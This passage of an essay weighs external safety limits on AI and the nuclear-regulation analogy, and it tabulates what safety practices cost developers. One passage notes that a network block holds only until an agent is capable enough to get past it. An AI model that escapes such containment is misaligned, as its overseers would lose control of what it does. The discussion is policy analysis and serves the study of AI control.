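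Other commenters suggested methods that don't require anybody to specify everything the AI should do. Leveson's approach starts from the outcomes to avoid. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, engineers treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state the device must never enter. A second suggestion was to build reliable systems from unreliable AIs by having many copies check one another, although copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the checks less effective. A third was an off switch that cuts the power to a data centre and is simple enough for engineers to understand completely.

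These proposals all put the limit outside the model. A blocked network connection works regardless of the agent's goals, so nobody has to get those goals right first, but it stops working once the agent is good enough to get past it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long external limits will hold. They are clearly worth having for coding agents in 2026, since basic isolation would have prevented some of the year's break-ins. A list of approved network addresses would be little help against the AGI that Byrnes has in mind, which would run companies across the world and invent new technology. One commenter gave the field about five years either to reach the standard that Byrnes describes or to pause.

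### What the nuclear comparison is good for

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology has become a small academic field. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They fall into four groups. Three cover the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival states, and international institutions. The fourth, on safety rules within a country, is closest to what Robinson proposed. It is relatively new, and Hatz describes it as quite optimistic.

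Critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. They argue that AI is software and so is hard to monitor, that it changes much faster than reactors do, and that private companies dominate it. They add that people disagree about AI's dangers in a way they didn't about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things aren't closely alike. It can provide concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

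There are sound reasons to study nuclear power, but they don't show that an AI company should run like a nuclear plant. Concepts such as hidden failure and common cause transfer easily because they describe barriers in general, but a reactor's operating limits don't because they depend on the physics of that reactor. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which more safety spending can raise the risk during a race, because companies that feel safer release less mature systems sooner.

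### Would nuclear rules bring nuclear costs?

The most practical objection to the proposal is that safety rules helped make nuclear power too slow and expensive to build. Vogtle 3 and 4, twin reactors in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, at least twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. If regulators made AI too slow and expensive to develop, people would wait longer for any benefits, in medicine for example, and customers might turn to developers who ignored the rules. Similarly, where expensive reactors went unbuilt, power companies often burned coal, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents do.

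Safety rules account for an uncertain share of the cost. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt halfway through. But reliability is expensive even without a regulator. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had worked for years on large cloud-computing systems, wrote that beyond about 99.9 percent, each further improvement costs far more than the last. Engineers have to leave out features they can't prove correct, make changes more slowly, and investigate anomalies that did no harm. The commenter expected any company that worked this way to become irrelevant because of competition.

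The costs vary enormously between practices, though, and some of them are already known.

| Practice | What it costs an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Checking that a sandbox has no open internet connection | Seconds |
| A hazard analysis of one service, as in Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models | About a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors |
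| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with capabilities research | 14 days |
| Showing that a day-long task fails less than once in 10,000 times | A month, with a thousand copies running and no failures |
| Government approval before training | Unknown, and possibly years |

Nothing in the first four rows would make a large developer irrelevant. OpenAI paused for eleven days in September and remained one of the leading companies. The objection is much stronger against the last row. A regulator that took two years to approve a training run would be ruling on a design its developer had already abandoned. It would also need a way to judge whether the finished model would be safe, which nobody has.

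Whether a long delay seems harmful depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. People who expect AI mainly to cure diseases will see each month of waiting as lives lost. But anyone who agrees with Byrnes that developers don't yet understand what they are building will want the delay, as long as it applies to every developer and researchers use it to gain that understanding.
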